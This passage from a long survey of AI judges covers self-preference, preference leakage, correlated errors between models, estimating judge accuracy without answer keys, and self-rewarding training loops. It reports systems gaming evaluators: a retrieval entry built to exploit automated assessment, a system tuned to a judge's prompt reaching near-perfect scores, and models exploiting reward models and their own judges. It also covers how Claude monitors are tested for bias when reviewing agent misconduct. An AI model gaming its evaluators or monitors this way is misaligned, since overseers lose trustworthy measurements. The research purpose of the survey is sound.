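The study has its own circularity because two other AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which answers were equally good. A model that appears to favour itself may only disagree with those two about quality. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. On pairs chosen to be difficult, their groups matched the automated verdicts 79.8% of the time.

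*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were given 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model picked 20 as the most useful, and did this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, with no indication of which model had made each one. Two judges gave nearly every selection one of the same few scores. With those two excluded, and after adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness, models scored their own selections an average of only 0.003 points higher.

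The result changed when the researchers labelled the selections. Judges gave an average score of about 4.9 to selections labelled "your own selection" and about 4.5 to those labelled as another language model's work. False labels had the same effect as true ones, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the label that credited them. Developers can avoid this bias by hiding the author from the judge. The result without labels may not hold for ordinary prose, where a judge could still respond to a familiar style.

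The AI company Anthropic tests for a similar effect because it uses its Claude models to review the behaviour of other Claude models. In the test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a weaker model produced records of an AI agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. The model under test scored each record for safety on a ten-point scale, with instructions that named either Claude or another company's model as the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the records labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, reports a clear bias again, though only of about 0.1 points.

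The test compares two scores for the same record under different labels, so these small numbers measure only how much the label changes the score. Part of any difference could reflect the name's reputation, since an earlier study that Chae and colleagues cite found that the label "Claude" also raised scores from other companies' judges. More importantly, if Claude models fail to notice some type of misconduct, they will miss it under both labels, and the measured bias will be zero.

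### When the judge helped to train the model

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model later acts as judge, it grades work that imitates its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The larger models (the teachers) then judged contests between pairs of the trained copies (the students). The researchers measured how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under both students' teachers, as a percentage of that average. For example, a student that wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does averages 50%, so the excess is 10 percentage points, or 20% of the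 average.

The excess between GPT-4o and Gemini averaged about 24% over two collections of prompts. These two judges saw the same contests, so they could not both have been right about which student was better. The excess between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the pair. The bias also appeared when the judge was a model related to the teacher rather than the teacher itself.

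Hiding which model wrote an answer does not help here. The judges favoured their students' answers even though they were poor at recognising them when asked. They were presumably responding to habits of content and style that the students had picked up, which remain in the text without a label.

To avoid a related judge, a developer must know which models contributed to the training data, and this is often hard to find out. Anthropic, for instance, states that it trained both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 partly on synthetic data from other models, but does not name those models. Web pages also contain growing amounts of AI-written text, so a model may learn from text a judge wrote without anyone planning it.

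### Different companies, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

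Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for accuracy:

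κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probability each model gives to every option. The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are a and b, and each question has n options, it is

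ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (n − 1)

The first term covers questions that both answer correctly, and the second covers questions on which both happen to choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly and give the same wrong answer to six. They agree on 92 questions, which are the six shared errors and 86 that both got right. But two equally accurate models with unrelated errors would be expected to agree on about 81% (0.81 + 0.01/3 ≈ 0.813), so the 92% figure is a poor measure of how much their errors overlap. κₚ corrects for this expected agreement. Here it is (0.92 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.57, on a scale where unrelated errors give 0 and identical ones give 1.

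Goel and colleagues then asked AI judges to grade written answers without showing them the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them by this measure, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. Self-preference may therefore be the extreme case of a broader tendency to favor similar models, since a judge is most similar to itself. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

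The finding that more capable models make more similar errors deserves some caution. Answer keys contain mistakes, and when two good models both give the true answer to such a question, both are marked wrong, which counts as a shared error. As models become more accurate, these false errors make up a larger share of their remaining errors, so similarity would appear to rise even if nothing else changed. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few ways to be wrong, and some wrong options are more tempting than others. This is a real cause of shared error, but the size of its effect may differ in open-ended work. Both studies also used models that newer ones have since overtaken.

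### The same prompt on both sides of a search engine

Researchers in document retrieval, the study of search systems, have debated circular evaluation unusually directly. They traditionally test a search system by having people read the documents it finds and mark which are relevant to the query. NIST, the US standards institute, has organised such tests since 1992 in a programme called TREC.

The organisers of TREC 2024 tried replacing human assessors with a language model. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared the results for 77 entries from 19 teams. The model was more lenient than the people but ranked the entries in much the same order. When people worked with the model's help, their rankings were not noticeably closer to the purely human ones than the model's own were. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded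 that automated assessments could replace human ones for comparing systems.

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz replied in *LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) that many search systems already use a language model as their last step. The model scores each candidate document's relevance and moves the highest-scoring ones to the top. If the evaluator is the same model with a similar prompt, it will rate the top documents as relevant because it has in effect already chosen them.

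Suppose the model overrates pages that repeat the words of the query. The search system ranks such pages first, and the evaluator gives them high marks for the same reason. The system's score rises, though a person using it would find the results no better. As evidence that the danger was real, Clarke and Dietz's reply also cited an entry that was built to exploit the automated assessment and received an artificially high score.

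Both sides can be right, because a close match between two rankings can hide a serious error about one system. Suppose an AI judge ranks 20 systems exactly as people do, except that it moves the 15th system to first place. Only 14 of the 190 pairs change order, so Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings on which 1 is perfect, would still be 0.85. But anyone who chose the judge's top system would get one that people ranked 15th. The 2024 result is good evidence about entries whose builders were not optimizing for the judge, but it becomes less relevant as more builders use models and prompts similar to the judge's inside their products.

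Dietz and colleagues tested a more extreme case in *Insider Knowledge*. They took a system that searches for documents and writes an answer from them, and modified it to tailor its answers to an AI judge. It reached nearly perfect scores when it had access to or could predict parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the list of facts that a good answer should contain.

In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, an article for software developers, Dietz concludes that no improvement to the prompt will fix a circular judge. Dietz recommends that human experts list the facts a good answer must include, called nuggets, and that a language model only check whether each nugget appears in the answer. This way, a person decides what matters, and the model only does matching, which it does very reliably.

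The advice is sound for systems that share a model or prompt with their judge, but the article also treats most single-prompt judges as ineffective. The legal question-answering study described earlier is a counterexample, since its judge separated good answers from bad ones quite well. Nuggets are also much less useful if a language model writes them, because a system built on a similar model may be able to guess them.

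### Judges that are consistent and wrong

Developers often repeat an evaluation to see whether the judge gives the same verdict again. This reveals random errors but not systematic ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from the social sciences to make this distinction. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

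Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies and collected about 541,000 judgments. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency between repeated runs, but its choice between two answers depended strongly on their order. It compared every pair in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but one won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as repeatable, at 0.988, and one position won about 62% of the time. Both judges repeated the same mistake across runs, which raises a consistency score.

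The choice of test also mattered greatly. On MT-Bench, which records which of two answers human experts preferred, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it ranked 20th, with a kappa of 0.283, compared with 0.875 for the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6. A judge that matches human preferences well can therefore still be bad at identifying the correct answer.

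Norman and colleagues also warn that percentage agreement makes judges look better than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human experts on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. If the three verdicts were equally common, 84.9% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.77. The warning is still useful, but much of the remaining gap probably arises because they left out ties when they calculated the percentage.

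The study shows that a judge's stability is not evidence that it avoids the mistakes of the models it grades. The study did not measure whether judges repeat those mistakes.

Comparing AI judges with people is a better check if both are measuring the same thing. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed several studies that used SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 by comparing five summaries side by side. One later study had its judge score each summary alone from 1 to 3, and another confused poor fluency with "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech. In such studies, a judge's scores may correlate with the human ratings without anyone knowing what the two have in common.

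### Would a judge from another company solve the problem?

Using another company's judge helps, but how much depends on why the judge and the system share errors. It prevents a model from favouring its own text, though it may introduce a different bias, and hiding the author's name is a simpler way to remove bias caused by labels. It prevents preference leakage only if neither the judge nor its relatives contributed to the model's training data. In retrieval, the system and its evaluator become less likely to score documents identically, but a builder who knows a judge's prompt can still tune a system to that judge.

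Shared errors are the main limit on what an AI judge can catch. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, so a judge from another company should catch some that a judge from the same company would miss. For example, if a model gets ten questions wrong, a judge from the same company might share six of those errors and a judge from another company four. Switching to the outside judge would raise the number of errors caught from four to six, but the other four would still pass and would now appear to have a second company's support.

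A developer could look for a judge whose errors overlap less, but that judge will often be less accurate, because the most accurate judges are the ones whose errors tend to coincide across companies. GPT-4o, for example, had a kappa of only 0.309 on JudgeBench, so it would add many errors of its own even if they were unrelated to A's.

Another option is to have one language model check another's verdicts. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this approach. One system used several models to filter out unreliable verdicts, and improved precision on JudgeBench by more than 15%. But a separate study of biases found that adding such a layer left judges about as consistent as a single model, and modestly improved how they handled the order of answers. The survey lists the models' shared biases as an unsolved problem.

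Whether the same company made the judge and the model is a poor guide to whether the judge is independent. A more direct test is to give both the same questions with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake. The result applies only to questions like those in the test, and someone still has to supply the answers.

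## What can agreement between judges prove without independent answers?

Reference labels are expensive, so developers often check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with other judges. High agreement does not establish accuracy, because the judges may share errors. Disagreement is more informative, because it proves that at least one judge is wrong. To measure the judges' accuracy, a developer must either assume something about how their errors overlap or get some independent answers. AI judges can reduce the number of independent answers needed, but usually by less than half when the model under test is as good as the judge.

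### Three explanations for 90% agreement

Suppose two judges mark outputs as good or bad and give the same verdict on 90% of them. With only two possible verdicts, the judges agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If each judge errs on a share e of the outputs, and their errors are independent, then

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.9

The solutions are e ≈ 0.053 and e ≈ 0.947, so each judge is either about 95% accurate or about 5% accurate. A developer could produce 5% accuracy by swapping the labels "good" and "bad" in both judges' instructions, which would not change the agreement rate.

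Now suppose that both judges always fail on the same 20% of outputs and err independently on the rest. They agree on all of that 20%, so the other 70 percentage points of agreement must come from the remaining 80% of outputs. On those, they agree 0.7/0.8 = 87.5% of the time:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.875

The smaller solution is e ≈ 0.067. Each judge is right on 93.3% of the remaining 80% of outputs and wrong on the other 20%, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.933, or about 75%, although the developer still sees 90% agreement.

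When two judges agree on 90% of outputs, exactly one of them is wrong about each of the other 10%. Their error rates must add up to at least 10%, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 95%. By the same reasoning, it cannot be below 5%, but it could be anywhere between the two. Assuming independent errors therefore gives nearly the highest accuracy consistent with the evidence.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

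In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating judges' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority verdicts, and estimates each judge's error rates against them. It then recalculates how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to judges with lower estimated error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

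A case with three judges shows where the information comes from. Suppose that each judge errs equally often on good and bad outputs, and that their errors are independent. Let a = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss. For judges 1 and 2,

2 × agreement − 1 = a₁a₂

and the same holds for the other pairs. Three agreement rates then determine three accuracies, because

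a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃)

Suppose three judges mark outputs as pass or fail, and their errors are independent. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 86% of outputs, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. Accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80% would produce these rates, but so would accuracies of 5%, 10% and 20%. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's method to AI judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote, which assumes that the majority is usually right.

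Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that doctors can estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who has the disease, if they apply both tests to two populations with different disease rates. Each population yields three independent figures, because the shares of the four possible pairs of results must add up to 100%. That gives six figures for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a veterinary study that used this approach, lists three conditions: the disease rates must differ, the tests must behave the same way in both populations, and the tests' errors must be independent among animals with the same true condition.

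A developer could try the same thing by running two judges on the outputs of a strong model and a weak one. But the judges would have to be equally good at catching both models' mistakes, which is doubtful if they share more errors with one model than with the other.

Medical tests often don't make errors independently either. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that different tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or may all be less sensitive in mild cases. Similarly, AI judges may all miss subtle mistakes.

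Shared errors can make the method favour the wrong judges. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are AI systems that are each 80% accurate but make nearly the same mistakes, so they agree on 96% of outputs. Judge 3 is a human expert who is 95% accurate, makes independent errors and agrees with each AI judge on 77% of outputs. The formula above then estimates accuracy at 98% for each AI judge and 78% for the expert, because the AI judges' shared mistakes count as agreement, which raises their estimates and lowers the expert's. Torrance (1994) examined how dependent errors distort such estimates for medical tests in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*.

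Asking one model the same question several times doesn't solve the problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated verdicts on the same item were strongly correlated for every model and prompt tested. A simple version of the statistical method that treated these verdicts as independent was overconfident and biased. The study adds a parameter for the correlation to better estimate how much evidence the repeated verdicts provide, but this can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. A whole panel can also make the same mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

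### What developers can detect without labels

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreement between judges to raise an alarm without needing correct answers. Suppose a developer requires two judges to be at least 90% accurate, and they disagree on 30 of 100 outputs. If both met the requirement, they would make at most 20 errors in total, but 30 disagreements require at least 30 errors. At least one judge therefore fell below 90%. The alarm can't identify which one, but under these conditions it gives no false alarms.

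The principle is sound, but the published demonstration is less convincing. GPT-4 and a human panel graded 25 comparisons between chatbot answers as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that they could not both have been right more than half the time on every type of verdict. The published counts don't support this. If the panel's grades were all correct, GPT-4 would have been right on 3 of the 4 wins for the first answer, 10 of the 18 wins for the second and all 3 ties, which is more than half of each type.

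A follow-up paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), compares these alarms to smoke alarms and acknowledges that logic alone can never show that judges who agree are wrong. If A wrongly says that old window glass has sagged and B approves, there is no disagreement to set off an alarm.

Educational testing offers other statistics that need no answer key, but they may reflect the test material rather than the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had assembled the answers from prepared statements and so knew the correct verdict on every point. KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for perfect ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing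 the range of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative. The judge credited 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

A developer can also learn about a judge by changing its input in a way that should not affect the verdict. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that prefer elaborate answers. They assumed that the chance of answer i beating another depends on its apparent quality,

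φᵢ = θᵢ + cxᵢ

where θᵢ is its true quality, xᵢ is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and c is the judge's preference for elaboration. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves φ unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether elaborate answers win because they are better or because the judge likes elaboration. In 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

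Correcting for elaboration without further evidence implicitly assumes that elaboration is unrelated to quality. Where that was true, the correction increased the share of the best answers that five biased judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On two other collections, SummEval and Nectar, it made the results worse.

One solution is to write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. The two are equal in quality by construction, so any consistent preference must come from the judge. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version every time. But developers can only use this method to test for biases they have already thought of, and rewording an answer won't reveal a judge's factual errors, such as a false belief about glass. The other solution is to obtain a few trusted labels and check whether the correction brings the ranking closer to them.

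### Correcting a judge's pass rate

With reference labels, a developer can estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity and correct the pass rate it reports. A judge passes some good outputs and some bad ones, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

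If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.30 passes 90% of a model's outputs, the corrected rate is 0.20/0.26, or about 77%. Of 1,000 outputs, about 769 are good, and the judge passes 738 of them. It also passes 162 of the 231 bad ones, for a total of 900.

Now suppose the labels come from a related model that misses many of the same bad outputs as the judge. It labels only 70 outputs as bad, and the judge rejects 63 of those, so specificity appears to be 0.90. Sensitivity still appears to be 0.96. The corrected rate becomes 0.80/0.86, or 93%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 90%. It equals the share of outputs that the related model labelled as good, because the correction makes the judge's result match the labels. The correction therefore moves the result towards the truth only if the labels are more accurate than the judge.

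Even with good labels, the corrected rate is considerably uncertain when the judge is poor. The formula divides by 0.26 in this example, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of almost four in the corrected one. Specificity is also hard to measure because it can be estimated only from bad outputs. If people find 50 bad outputs and the judge rejects 15 of them, the uncertainty in specificity alone gives the corrected 77% a margin of error of about 11 percentage points in either direction.

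*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, with error bars that cover both the test outputs and the labelled ones. The correction gives a more precise answer than spending the same labelling budget on human evaluation alone only if the judge is accurate enough. None of the judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough for this.

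Other methods use the labels more efficiently by combining the judge's verdicts with the pass rate in the labelled sample. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the correction above gave error bars about ten times wider than the best of these methods. Unlike the correction, however, these methods are generally valid only when the labelled sample contains the same share of good outputs as the test set.

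This advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that error rates measured on one AI agent do not in general carry over to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as a particular problem for comparing models. Suppose two models have a true pass rate of 77%, but the judge's specificity is 0.30 for the first and 0.60 for the second, because the judge shares more errors with the first. The judge passes 90% of the first model's outputs and 83% of the second's. If the developer corrects both figures with a specificity of 0.30, the second model's estimated pass rate falls to about 50%, and the false gap between the models widens from 7 percentage points to 27.

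### Why a judge may save at most half the labels

A developer could label some outputs from every new model instead of reusing error rates measured on another model. An AI judge might then reduce the number of labels needed, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that the judge can at best halve that number when it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

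The basic method uses the judge's verdicts on a large set of outputs and correct labels for a small random sample. The developer averages the verdicts, then uses the labelled sample to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Even with unlimited free verdicts, no unbiased method of this general kind can make the labelled sample worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its actual size, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels. Under the theorem's condition, ρ² is at most one half, so the sample is worth at most twice its size.

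The reason is the uncertainty that remains after the judge gives its verdict. Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are good. The variance of the correct labels is b(1 − b), and the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance. For each verdict, let r be the share of outputs with that verdict that are good. The remaining variance is the average of r(1 − r).

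Someone who used these shares to guess the labels, choosing "good" with probability r, would be right with probability

r² + (1 − r)² = 1 − 2r(1 − r)

Dorner and colleagues show that if r, the probability that the judge agrees with the correct label, is at least 1/2 and averages at most b, then the average of r(1 − r) is at least (1 − b)/2. This is at least 1/(2b) of the original variance, b(1 − b). Since b cannot exceed 1, at least half of the variance remains.

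Suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs are good, and the judge rejects all 100 bad ones along with 100 good ones. The judge is right on 900 outputs, the same number as the model. Every output it passes is good, so only the 200 it rejects are uncertain. With this judge, an evaluation that would have needed 1,000 labels needs about 556. A judge that passed everything would also be right on 900 outputs, but it would save no labels.

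The theorem applies to yes/no scores and random samples, and assumes that nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance. Its most important condition is that the judge makes at least as many mistakes in grading as the model makes on the task. If the judge makes only a tenth as many, the limit rises from 2 to 20. This can happen when grading is easier than the task, for instance because the judge has the official answer or the source documents. Such an accurate judge is harder to find when developers evaluate their newest models on open-ended work, since there may be no better model to use.

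In experiments with the MMLU exam and chatbot comparisons, yes/no verdicts reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The reduction was usually well below that. By the same arithmetic, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.30 would reduce 1,000 labels only to about 870, even though it is slightly more accurate than the model it judges (81% against 77%).

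The theorem does not depend on shared errors, but shared errors can make the problem worse. Dorner and colleagues consider models that are right wherever the judge is right, and sometimes where it is wrong. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers to score other models. A model that answers those 84 and six others correctly disagrees with the judge on six questions, so it scores 94. A better model that answers those 84 and 11 others correctly scores only 89. Such a judge ranks these models in reverse order of accuracy, and even with the best correction it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a ninth.

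### Consensus or a few labelled sets?

UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, tries to improve AI judges without human labels by moving them closer to their collective opinion. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten language models judge pairs of one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, as used in chess, in which a model gains points by winning, and more for beating a stronger opponent. A small neural network then learned to adjust how much each verdict counted so that each judge's ratings would move toward the average of all the judges' ratings.

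The network received numerical descriptions of the two answers and of the answer the judge would have given, which could help it detect a preference for familiar text. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained network on 100 new prompts with human preferences. The spread between the judges' ratings fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

A second version of UDA, which did not receive the judge's own answer, brought the judges even closer together, reducing the spread by 66.2%. But the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than before any adjustment. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus". A developer who looked only at agreement would have chosen the worse version. The only evidence that UDA worked came from the human labels, which were not used to train it.

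The simple average of the judges' original ratings correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than the typical judge's ratings did after UDA. These correlations cover only ten models, so small differences mean little, but the original average was evidently a good target. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judges' biases partly cancelled out, since some judges overrated their own answers and others underrated theirs. They acknowledge that if most judges had shared a bias, UDA might have reinforced it.

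*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that shared a bias. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then judged one another's feedback. People labelled each comment from six of the models as valid or invalid, and between 86.5% and 95.4% of each model's comments were valid. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer on those.

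Jain and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the share of valid comments that each model wrote:

| Method | Use of human labels | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate single judge | None | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | None | 14.8, or 4.8 after repairing missing verdicts |
| Reject a comment if any four judges do | To choose the number four | 2.8 |
| Statistical model of judges' errors | None | 15.8 |
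| The same statistical model | Labels for five models | 1.2 |

The statistical model applies the equation for the observed pass rate to every pairing of a writer and a judge. It uses the 196 observed rates to estimate 42 unknowns: the accuracy of each writer and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. Although the rates outnumber the unknowns, they fit many different sets of values, because changes in the judges' error rates can, within limits, offset an increase in all the writers' accuracies. Labels for a single writer's comments resolve this by showing how often each judge errs, and one labelled set was enough to match the best voting method.

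The final figure of 1.2 looks slightly better than it is because it is an average error over six tests, each on the one model whose labels the researchers had held back, while the 2.8 for the four-judge veto is the largest of six errors. Predicting that each of these models would match the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3. The judges' verdicts therefore added useful information, but much of the accuracy came from the labels. The method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every writer, an assumption that may not hold for a new model that makes different kinds of mistakes.

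### When consensus helps

Combining judges works well when their errors are unrelated. If three judges are each 80% accurate and make independent errors, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Partial overlap gives a result in between. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. With the same average correlation between errors, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones.

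Consensus therefore reduces random variation and biases that differ from judge to judge. UDA's judges had biases that partly cancelled out, whereas the judges of programming feedback were nearly all too lenient. The verdicts alone don't show a developer which situation applies, but a small labelled sample can.

Jain and colleagues suggest that future work could save effort by concentrating labeling on comments where the judges disagree. Those labels would help settle disputes and compare the judges, but they would leave out the invalid comments that all 14 judges missed. To find shared errors, people need to check a random sample of the outputs where the judges agree. If the judges are wrong on 5% of those outputs, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake.

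## What happens when a model and its evaluator are trained on each other?

A model that trains on its own verdicts usually improves at first, sometimes as much as if it had trained on correct answers. If the training continues long enough, the model often ends up agreeing with its evaluator on nearly everything while its accuracy falls. The training loops that stayed stable had an answer key, a fixed set of labels or mostly easy questions. Even a stable loop can train a model to do what its evaluator scores highly instead of what the developers wanted.

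### Pushing against a fixed reward model

In the simplest arrangement, only the model changes and the evaluator stays fixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model gets better at scoring highly on a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold standard. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train other reward models, mostly much smaller, called proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

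The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. One way of optimising was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy liked best. The gold score then followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, in which the model itself changes, gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores. A penalty for straying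 from the original model only had the effect of stopping early.

Random errors in the proxy would not easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real and half is noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise has some other distribution or the proxy has another kind of error. For instance, the proxy may badly overrate some answers that the original model hardly ever wrote.

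The reference in this experiment was itself a model. If the gold model overrated long-winded answers, the proxies would learn to do so too, and both scores would rise as the answers grew longer. The experiment measured how far a proxy departs from the gold model, and people might have noticed the answers getting worse before the gold score fell. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found the same kind of curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but its reference was also a model, GPT-4. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons, which a developer would need when deciding how many human ratings to buy.

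### A model that marks its own work

A frozen reward model can't improve along with the model it trains. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) therefore had one model write several answers to a prompt and then score them, following an instruction to act as a judge. Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model writes and scores the next batch.

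After three rounds of training, a version of Meta's Llama 2 70B outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Yuan and colleagues report that it had also become a better judge. However, GPT-4 Turbo picks the winners on that leaderboard, so the trained model may have learned habits that AI judges overrate.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this method neglects the judge, whose feedback stops being useful as the answers improve and which the model then learns to exploit. A later method called Meta-Rewarding also has the model grade its own judgments and trains it on those grades. It includes an explicit correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, which was possible because that bias was already well known. Having the same model grade its own judgments offers much weaker protection against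 a bias that nobody has noticed.

A toy project shows that a model's own rewards may do little to constrain its behaviour. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave each of its answers a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Most of the questions were about the model itself. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one described its answer as a complete draft that deserved full marks. Because the rewards came from the model alone, nothing favoured one outcome over another.

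### Training on the majority vote

Mathematical questions allow a simpler form of self-reward, since it is easy to see whether two final answers match. The method in Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, repeats four steps:

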